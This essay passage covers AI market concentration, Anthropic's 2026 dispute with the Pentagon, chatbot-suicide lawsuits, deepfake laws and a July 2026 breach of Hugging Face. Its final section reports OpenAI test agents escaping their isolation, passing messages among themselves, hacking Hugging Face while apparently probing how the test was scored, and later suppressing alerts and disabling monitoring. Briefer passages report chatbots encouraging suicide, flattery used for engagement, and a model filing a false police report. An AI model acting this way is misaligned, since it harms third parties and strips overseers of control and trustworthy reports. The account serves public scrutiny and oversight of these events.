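| Rival's pace | Leader's position after a year | Rival's position after a year | Gap | Time the rival needs to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace throughout | 28 | 12 | 16 | 16 months |
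| 1.5 times the old pace, by copying the leader | 28 | 18 | 10 | about 7 months |
| Old pace for four months, then twice as fast | 28 | 20 | 8 | 4 months |
| Twice as fast from the start | 28 | 24 | 4 | 2 months |

The most realistic case is probably that the rival doubles its pace four months after the leader does. If the speed-up comes from having a good enough model, the rival gets the same speed-up once it builds an equally good one, and it stays four months behind. The lead grows in calendar time only if something, such as a shortage of chips or engineers, stops the rival from repeating the leader's steps. But even a constant lead can become more dangerous, because the leader now makes twice as much progress in four months. In effect, it has more time to do something that the rival can't undo.

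There is good evidence from 2026 that AI speeds up AI research. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, so the finding deserves more weight than a company's estimate of its own progress. But it compares Anthropic with AI help to Anthropic without it. Other frontier companies also use AI in their research, and a lead widens only by the difference between the speed-ups. If AI made the leader 1.9 times as fast and its rival 1.7 times as fast, a four-month lead would grow in a year to 6.4 months of research at the old pace. The rival, at its new pace, could cover that gap in less than four months.

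Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. On 30 November he said that models still could not build their successors without human intervention, but might soon be able to. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

A company could also try to make a temporary lead permanent without self-improving AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that it might file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use its influence while it lasts to shape national and international regulation, which would be regulatory capture.

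### One flawed model under many services

A concentrated market can fail badly even if nobody in it wants power. When banks, hospitals and government offices all run software built on one model, a flaw in that model reaches all of them at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike similarly crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals.

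Suppose every supplier's model has a 10 per cent chance of failing seriously in a given year. If one supplier serves everybody, all services have a 10 per cent chance of failing together. If five suppliers have equal shares and fail independently, the chance of a total failure is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. On average the same 10 per cent of services fail, but the chance that at least one supplier fails rises to 41 per cent. Having several suppliers therefore replaces rare total failures with frequent partial ones. This benefits society if a total failure does more than five times the damage of a one-fifth failure. That seems likely for hospitals, because in a partial failure a hospital whose system is down can send patients to one whose system still works.

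The calculation assumes independent failures, which is doubtful for AI. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) describes strings of text that made openly available models comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on commercial models from OpenAI and Google, but rarely on Anthropic's. Companies that train their models on much the same text with similar methods may share undiscovered weaknesses. They may also rent computers from the same cloud provider, and an outage there would stop several of them at once.

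Most such failures would end when engineers fixed the model, so they would fall short of Stead and Hobbs's definition. But a flaw can last if the alternatives have disappeared, because a government that depends on the system may have to keep using it even after discovering the flaw.

### Political leverage: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies something a government cannot do without has leverage over it. Stead and Hobbs warn that whoever controls indispensable AI could dictate terms and resist being governed. The government also has leverage, because it is a large customer and makes the law. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, each used its leverage.

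The American military already had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in classified systems when its dispute with the company began in February, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article that draws on Al Jazeera and Reuters. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from its terms of use, and Anthropic refused. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic would not allow fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

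On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The government normally reserves this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The label let the department stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their defence work, so the pressure went well beyond cancelling Anthropic's own contracts.

The Pentagon argues that it can't rely on a tool that may refuse an order. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is what defence suppliers do. His description is broader than the two limits Anthropic says it defended. In court, the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Officials feared that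 people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's side, since voters choose the government that commands the armed forces but have no say over Anthropic's managers.

Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about the risks of AI. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, agreed. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling struck down one of the two designations.

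On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes much of the difference between the rulings to the wording of the two statutes. Lin applied a law about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system. The Washington court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority concluded the department did not have to prove hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought it did. The majority also held that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. It treated the department's failure to follow the procedures the act requires before a designation as a harmless error.

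By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The same is true of every company that trains a model for the government.

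The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that the ruling may turn a law against hostile or compromised suppliers into a tool against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and the government urged the court to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), Morse considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

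Neither side could quickly force the other to give way. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, which suggests it could not easily replace them. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has assessed that figure. But in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest public share offering so far.

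Competition helps explain this. Anthropic had thousands of business customers and could afford to lose one. The Pentagon had other suppliers, but it did not find one without limits. OpenAI's contracts with the department forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to the company's statement in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Since these limits resemble the ones Anthropic defended, the dispute may partly have been about who decides whether a use breaks them.

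If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its refusal would have given it a veto over part of American military policy. The government would have had to give in, do without the technology or take control of the company. A company's refusal to help with mass surveillance can protect citizens, much as the soldiers' refusal did in Moscow. But a company with a veto could also use it to win tax breaks or weaker regulation, and voters could not remove its managers.

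### Is a large market share necessary, or enough?

To seize power, a company would need the help of a government or AI that could replace the people who now enforce the law. A large market share provides neither, although the revenue from it might pay for both. A company with 80 per cent of the chatbot market would still have no soldiers. Courts could fine it, legislators could break it up, and its engineers could resign.

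A large market share isn't necessary for these dangers, either. A small supplier could hide a loyalty in a model that it sells to an army. A company that keeps its best model for internal use has no share of any market for that model, so the HHI, the standard measure of market concentration, would not reflect its exclusive access. And a government could automate its police using AI that it bought in a competitive market. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how power can concentrate in states through surveillance and automated administration, and notes that democracies have also increased their spending on AI surveillance. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant imagined the three largest private AI companies selling their data to a government that uses it to watch people. In this example the danger comes from the companies'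 partnership with the state, and it arises even though the three firms compete.

Market share matters because it determines what alternatives people have. When several good models exist, a government can change supplier, an engineer who objects to a project can work elsewhere, and auditors can use one company's model to examine another's. Competition therefore makes it easier to find models that are secretly loyal to someone, and it limits the damage when one model fails. Competition does much less to stop a president from filling the civil service with AI systems that obey only him.

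### Could several firms act as one?

Competition offers little protection if competitors cooperate against everyone else. In a simple economic model, *n* equal firms keep prices high and share a yearly profit of *M*, so each earns *M/n*. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes the whole *M* for a year, after which a price war eliminates all the firms' profits. Let *δ* be the value a firm places today on a dollar it will earn next year. Cooperation is then worth *M/(n(1 − δ))* to each firm and cheating is worth *M*, so cooperation lasts only if *δ* is at least *1 − 1/n*. Fewer firms can therefore keep cooperating even if they place less value on future profits, since two firms need a *δ* of at least 0.5 and five firms need at least 0.8.

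The model assumes that everyone notices cheating quickly, but frontier companies can train models in secret. A firm that expected a lead to widen would also have an unusually strong reason to cheat. A joint plot to seize power is less realistic than collusion on prices or contract terms because it would be harder to hold together. Any partner could expose it or use the others' AI against them.

Firms can also come to behave alike without an agreement if one powerful customer pressures them all. Other AI companies saw what happened to Anthropic when it turned down a contract term. If they drop their own limits in response, the government will be as free in how it uses AI as it would be with one compliant supplier.

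### Could a state take over a lone leader?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* raises the possibility that states in an extreme AI race might nationalise the leading companies. A single leading company would be the easiest target. One court order or police operation could give officials the strongest model, the computers that run it and authority over the people who understand it. With four companies at the frontier, a government that took over one would still face three others with comparable AI and the resources to challenge the takeover in court.

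This obstacle is limited because all the American frontier companies are subject to American law. Congress could place them under federal control with a single statute, and the supply chain ruling already lets the department exclude any of them. A legislature, independent courts and employees who can refuse to cooperate would do more to prevent a seizure than having several companies would.

A government takeover might be the right response to a company that was abusing its power. But it would give government officials exclusive access to the best models, one of the dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe. A state with a large enough lead might then forcibly stop every other AI programme, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns.

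### Are a few firms easier to supervise?

One serious argument for concentration is that a few companies are easier to oversee than many. An agency with 20 inspectors can send ten to each of two companies but only one to each of 20. The risk of accidents also grows with the number of developers. If each has a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4 per cent with two developers and 18 per cent with ten, and higher still if rivalry makes them less careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that when powerful capabilities spread widely, it is unclear whether anyone can monitor and govern them effectively.

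The argument for having only a few AI developers is strongest for disasters that any one developer could cause, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. But an ordinary failure would do far more damage at a company whose model runs half the economy than at one with a few customers.

Having few companies doesn't guarantee good inspection, either. Inspectors who see only one frontier company have nothing to compare it with, and must rely largely on what it tells them to judge whether its precautions are adequate. They also need access to the models' parameters and training data, which the audit team that failed in the experiment by Marks and colleagues lacked. METR was able to assess Anthropic's models because Anthropic agreed to it.

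Penalties also become harder to use. A regulator's last resort is to make a company stop, but a government won't do that to a supplier on which its army, hospitals and tax offices depend. With four or five frontier companies, inspectors could still visit each one regularly, and the government could suspend one and buy from the others. One or two companies would be easier to inspect, but suspending one would leave the government with one other supplier or none. If the officials supervising the companies were themselves trying to gain control, having only one company to supervise would make that easier.

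## Chatbot suicides and sexual deepfakes: lawsuits and laws that followed the harm

Governments mostly acted on two kinds of AI harm only after people had been hurt. Several people, some of them teenagers, killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and AI tools produced enormous numbers of sexual pictures of real people. Families sued, and legislators passed laws aimed at each harm.

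### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, downloaded Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. He mostly talked to ones modelled on *Game of Thrones*. He came to feel he was in love with one of them, spent more time alone and quit his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after the chatbot urged him to come home to it.

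This account comes from his mother, Megan Garcia, who sued in October 2024. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took it as true in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), as a court must when defendants ask it to dismiss a case before it has heard evidence. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, where both men had worked. Her claims included product liability, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

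The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case, because a chatbot's output is speech that its users have a right to receive. Conway agreed that a company may assert its users' rights, but held that this company first had to show that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music. Conway found that it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." She was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage, which left the company free to raise the argument again later.

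*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory and argues that the First Amendment has blocked similar suits against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also thinks Conway was wrong. The disagreement depends on whether the First Amendment protects what a listener receives or requires somebody who means to express something. Under the first reading, a chatbot's sentences qualify as easily as a novel's. Under the second, they may not, because nobody at Character Technologies chose the words that Setzer read.

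Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product, because courts have generally refused to extend strict product liability to the ideas in a book. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, she held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. A complaint that the app failed to check users' ages could therefore proceed, while a complaint about the content of a particular remark might not. This line is hard to draw for a chatbot, because Garcia mainly objected that the characters behaved too much like people, and they did so mostly through words.

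Google remained a defendant because Garcia alleged that it had built the underlying model and supplied computing power tailored to the start-up's needs. Conway distinguished this from a routine service that anyone can buy. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Futurism reported.

The parties settled in January 2026, before the court decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Character Technologies had already changed its product by then. When Garcia sued, it introduced a message directing users to a suicide helpline. It added a separate model for teenagers some weeks later, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

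### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon discussed suicidal thoughts with it. He died in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging that ChatGPT had given their son detailed instructions and encouragement.

Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded by arguing that Raine broke its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. OpenAI also claimed he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, years before he used the chatbot, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help.

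The argument from the terms of service looks weak. American product law generally holds manufacturers responsible for misuse they could have foreseen, and OpenAI presumably forbade such questions because it expected them. The argument about his history is more serious, because the parents must show that the chatbot contributed to his death. Outsiders can't judge this, since the chat logs are under seal.

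On 3 February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court Judge Stephen Murphy joined *Raine* with 11 other California cases (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused all 12 cases until a judge could take charge of them. One ruling on a shared question can now apply to every family, which saves money, but the Raines had to wait for the others.

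The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of the dead in five of the cases as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. In three others, the plaintiffs survived and allege psychological harm, which may make it harder for them to win compensation. In December 2025, according to Mondaq, a federal court dismissed gambling-addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings because New York's product-liability law requires a physical injury. California judges need not follow that ruling, but it shows how the law can exclude serious harm that isn't physical.

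As of May 2026, several legal questions were unsettled, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). One is whether ChatGPT is a product, since strict liability applies to products and OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". AI companies may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. This is unlikely to succeed, according to the article, because the plaintiffs are attacking the chatbot's design. California law prevents AI companies from escaping liability by claiming that their chatbots acted autonomously, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026).

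Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October. The main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also accuse it of using flattery and imitated emotion to keep people talking, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state can win by showing that OpenAI misled its customers, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the hardest issue in Raine.

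OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, although Thubron reports that it relaxed some restrictions on mental-health topics a month later. In September 2025 it added parental controls, which can alert a parent who has linked accounts with a child. A case filed in October 2026 raises doubts about how well these measures work. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the parents' claim that their son asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died in April 2026, and that nobody alerted them. If their account is correct, a known risk remained after a year of lawsuits and new safeguards.

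### Companion-chatbot laws and the FTC inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children who use them. The FTC was using its power to study an industry, so it did not accuse the companies of breaking the law, but the order can still lead to enforcement.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and directing users to help, and must remind users that they aren't talking to a person. California's law followed on 1 January 2026. It imposes similar duties and adds protections for children, including a reminder to take a break every three hours and measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation may sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

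The California law makes it easier to win a case like Garcia's, because a family can point to a specific duty that the company broke. But it covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, and companies may dispute whether that includes a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which Raine first used for homework.

### Deepfakes, Grok and the Take It Down Act

Tools that use AI to undress people in photographs began to spread in 2017. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) puts downloads of pornographic deepfake apps in the hundreds of millions. In January 2024, users viewed fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift about 50 million times in the hours before X removed them, according to EUobserver's *What is Europe doing about deepfake porn?*.

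The US Congress responded with the Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025. From that day it was a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms had a year to set up a removal system, and since 19 May 2026 they have had to take down such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The FTC enforces this duty. The removal rule would help a schoolgirl whose classmates keep a picture online for months, but it would have done little for Swift, because X could have met the deadline after millions of people had seen the images.

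The removal duty also came too late for the next large case. At the end of December 2025, users of X discovered that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs that others had posted and publish the results publicly on X. Entrevue says Grok contributed to millions of non-consensual sexual images, some of them of children. X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January. After further protest, it announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

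Publishing sexual deepfakes was already a crime, but the offence covers only nudity and sexual acts. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis, including one of the Swedish deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, and a prosecutor would have struggled to show that these broke the law. The Act also does not cover the tools, so a company may sell an app that undresses people in photos as long as somebody else publishes the picture.

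### The EU ban on the tools

European legislators banned the tools themselves. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to design the ban, told Entrevue that he decided to go after the technology because the European Commission had lacked the means to deal with the problem. Parliament was then considering a Commission proposal to simplify the AI Act, and members added the ban to it. Parliament and the Council agreed on the law on 7 May 2026 (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). It came into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

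The European Parliament's *AI Act* prohibits marketing an AI system that generates child sexual abuse material, or that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent, unless the system has adequate technical safeguards against doing so. It also prohibits using AI for these purposes. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban is harm-based, but it works much like an advance safety rule, because a company breaks it by selling an unsafe tool, even if there is no victim yet. The ban may not apply to the picture of Busch, because a bikini covers the intimate parts.

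Enforcement of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes started badly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying Politico, reports that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU still accessible on the first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires, 15 months after the deadline. The same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. This was a more practical move, because the makers of these apps may be hard to find but need an app store or a search engine to reach most customers.

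### How long the rules took

| Harm | Counted from | Rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and suicide | Setzer's death, February 2024 | New York law, November 2025 | 20 months |
| Chatbots and suicide | Setzer's death, February 2024 | California law, January 2026 | 22 months |
| Sexual deepfakes | First spread, late 2017 | US crime of publishing, May 2025 | about 7½ years |
| Sexual deepfakes | First spread, late 2017 | US removal duty, May 2026 | about 8½ years |
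| Sexual deepfakes | First spread, late 2017 | EU ban on the tools, December 2026 | about 9 years |

The starting dates are debatable. A Belgian newspaper reported in March 2023 that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and counting from then would add 11 months to both chatbot figures. Some governments acted on deepfakes much sooner, including Virginia, which extended its law on non-consensual sexual images to faked ones in 2019. Counted from the Grok scandal, the EU took only 11 months, largely because a suitable bill was already before Parliament.

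Companies responded faster than legislators. Character Technologies announced its first changes on the day Garcia sued, eight months after her son's death, and OpenAI announced parental controls within weeks of the Raine suit. The lawsuits were probably part of the reason, but press coverage and the FTC inquiry also put pressure on the companies.

Lagodinsky told Euronews (2026) that legislation is much slower than innovation and that governments can cope only by regulating in advance, according to risk. The deepfake delays support him. But the EU already had the world's most ambitious advance rules when Grok began producing images that undressed people, and it had to amend them to ban the practice.

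### Shavell's tests applied

Shavell's test of knowledge favours liability for chatbots, because the companies know far more than officials do. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. No regulator could have produced that figure. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) points out that governments mostly know what AI companies choose to tell them, and proposes that developers register their most advanced models and confidentially disclose their test results and known risks. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents, but only after someone has been hurt. Victims and the people treating them may also fail to recognise the cause, as Setzer's therapist did. Officials don't need inside information about undressing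 apps, by contrast, because the harmful use is the whole purpose of the product.

The two cases differ most in the defendants' ability to pay. OpenAI and Google can pay damages for a wrongful death, though no sum makes up for the loss of a child. The operator of an undressing website may have few assets and live abroad, so the threat of a judgment has little effect.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit is high in both cases. A family that never reads its child's chat history will not sue. Deepfake makers are often anonymous, and the victim may not know which tool made the picture. Shavell's remedy of higher damages could work against OpenAI, but not against a website that generates fake nudes.

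Handling these harms through liability suits is also expensive. Nine state courts will examine many of the same accusations against OpenAI, alongside the coordinated cases in San Francisco. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that a federal judge has allowed another suit, over a man who killed his mother and himself, to proceed alongside the state case about the mother's death. For deepfake victims, a removal request costs far less than a lawsuit.

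On these tests, lawsuits are a reasonable main tool against large chatbot companies, with specific legal duties such as California's to fill the gaps. They are a poor tool against undressing apps, and a ban that also covers app stores and search engines has a much better chance of working.

### What would competition have done?

Having more suppliers might make chatbots safer if parents chose the safer ones and companies competed for their trust. It might also lead companies to compete for people's attention and release products before testing them properly. In these two cases, the evidence points mostly to the second effect.

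Character.AI is the clearest example. Garcia alleged that Google refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hired them back. If her account is right, Google kept a risky product off the market out of caution, and a new company then supplied it. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose in 2025, similarly allege that OpenAI skipped safety tests on its GPT-4o model to keep up with Google. According to CNA, they say an earlier version of ChatGPT had refused to advise their son on drugs.

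These are plaintiffs' allegations, but customers' behaviour is consistent with them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. A company that makes its chatbot less agreeable risks losing users to competitors that don't.

The case against relying on competition is stronger for deepfakes, because the victim isn't the customer. If one chatbot won't make a fake nude of a classmate, the user can try another, and more suppliers make it more likely that one will do it. Concentration among app stores helped regulators, because most people get their apps from Apple or Google, and officials can pressure two companies more easily than hundreds of small ones.

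A monopolist would not necessarily have behaved better. A single chatbot company could still earn more by keeping people talking. Bernard and Hendrix note that the claims about engagement closely resemble those the states brought against Meta, which settled in August 2026 and has few rivals of its size in social media. Competition can also help plaintiffs who have to show that a safer design was feasible, because a rival's chatbot that ends such conversations is good evidence.

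### Do liability costs weigh more on small firms?

The cost of defending a case favours large firms, while damages need not, because they grow roughly with the number of people a company harms. Suppose one suit costs $5 million in lawyers and expert witnesses. That is 10 per cent of the yearly revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million, and about 0.04 per cent of the $13 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2025. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that lawsuits like Garcia's could extinguish the AI industry, though it also says the plaintiffs may lose.

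So far there is little sign of this. Character Technologies settled and stayed in business, and OpenAI, one of the richest companies in the industry, faces the heaviest litigation. The two effects also fall on different small firms. A careful start-up that intends to last must pay for lawyers and safeguards, while a careless one with few assets can ignore the threat. The EU's fines have the same weakness, because the maximum for a small firm is €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, whichever is lower. An undressing website with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000.

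The claims against Google may affect small firms more than any fine would. Conway let Garcia pursue Google partly because Google had tailored its cloud services to a start-up's needs. If other courts agree, cloud companies will have reason to demand more control over the young AI companies they supply, or to turn the riskier ones away. That might prevent some harm, but would also make new chatbot companies more dependent on a few large suppliers.

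## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: what after-the-fact enforcement could do

The chatbot and deepfake cases involved products that the public could use, but the July 2026 attack was carried out by models that OpenAI was testing internally. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers and which Nvidia has since agreed to buy. The model mainly responsible had never been on sale, and Hugging Face chose not to sue. Officials still responded, using laws written long before autonomous hacking by AI systems was a concern.

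### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack so it could choose safeguards for them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents (copies of a model that work through tasks on their own) were supposed to work separately and without internet access. From May onwards, agents in training found ways around both restrictions and began leaving messages for one another. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how serious it was, and the tests resumed.

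Over the next few days the agents got back online and attacked Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), the researchers found that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to work out how the test scored their answers.

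Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, staff linked it to the break-in the next day, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. The public learned of the attack quickly, but about eight weeks after OpenAI's staff had first seen agents breaking the rules.

OpenAI's account would help anyone suing it for negligence. A court deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care would compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

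### A victim that did not sue

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for computing power instead of suing. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that he requested $100 million worth and also wanted OpenAI to release complete records of what the models did. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree to either request.

Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Delangue said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, so it is hard to apply when no person told the agents to do so.

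Liability depends on victims who are willing to sue, and Hugging Face had reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, since its business is serving AI developers. Narechania and Sitaraman made the same point about antitrust, where firms in the AI stack often depend on the companies they would have to sue. Such dependence will become more common as the industry becomes more concentrated.

An outside group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued instead, asking a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The agents did not hack LASST itself, so it may struggle to show that it has a right to sue.

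### What OpenAI changed on its own

OpenAI made the quickest changes. It locked away the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI now requires the monitoring software for all training and tests in which its strongest models use tools. Staff must pause any activity that triggers the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

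These steps are specific, and OpenAI says they were expensive. But nobody outside the company could require them or stop OpenAI from dropping them later. A company that pauses alone also loses time to its rivals, which is one reason some AI executives later called for a joint slowdown. The steps also didn't solve the problem. In October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

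### Congress and the FTC

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 questions, demanded documents by 1 October and called OpenAI's decision to continue testing "reckless". Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models' risks. Senators can publicise what they learn and propose laws, but they can't fine a company or order it to compensate a victim.

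Hawley's questions were useful because the independent report had gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI commissioned the study and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators therefore didn't determine when OpenAI first knew of the agents' behaviour, which would be the central question in a negligence case. Hawley also complained that they had been unable to question the main model involved. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, but it could study only what OpenAI let it see. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since argued that independent investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete records and interview staff.

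The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), on 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, and on 26 October it ordered Anthropic executives to testify. The inquiry covers the whole industry and includes METR. Anthropic was under scrutiny partly because one of its models had sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could lead to substantial costs and to changes in how it designs its models. As of 4 November, the FTC had not taken action against either company.

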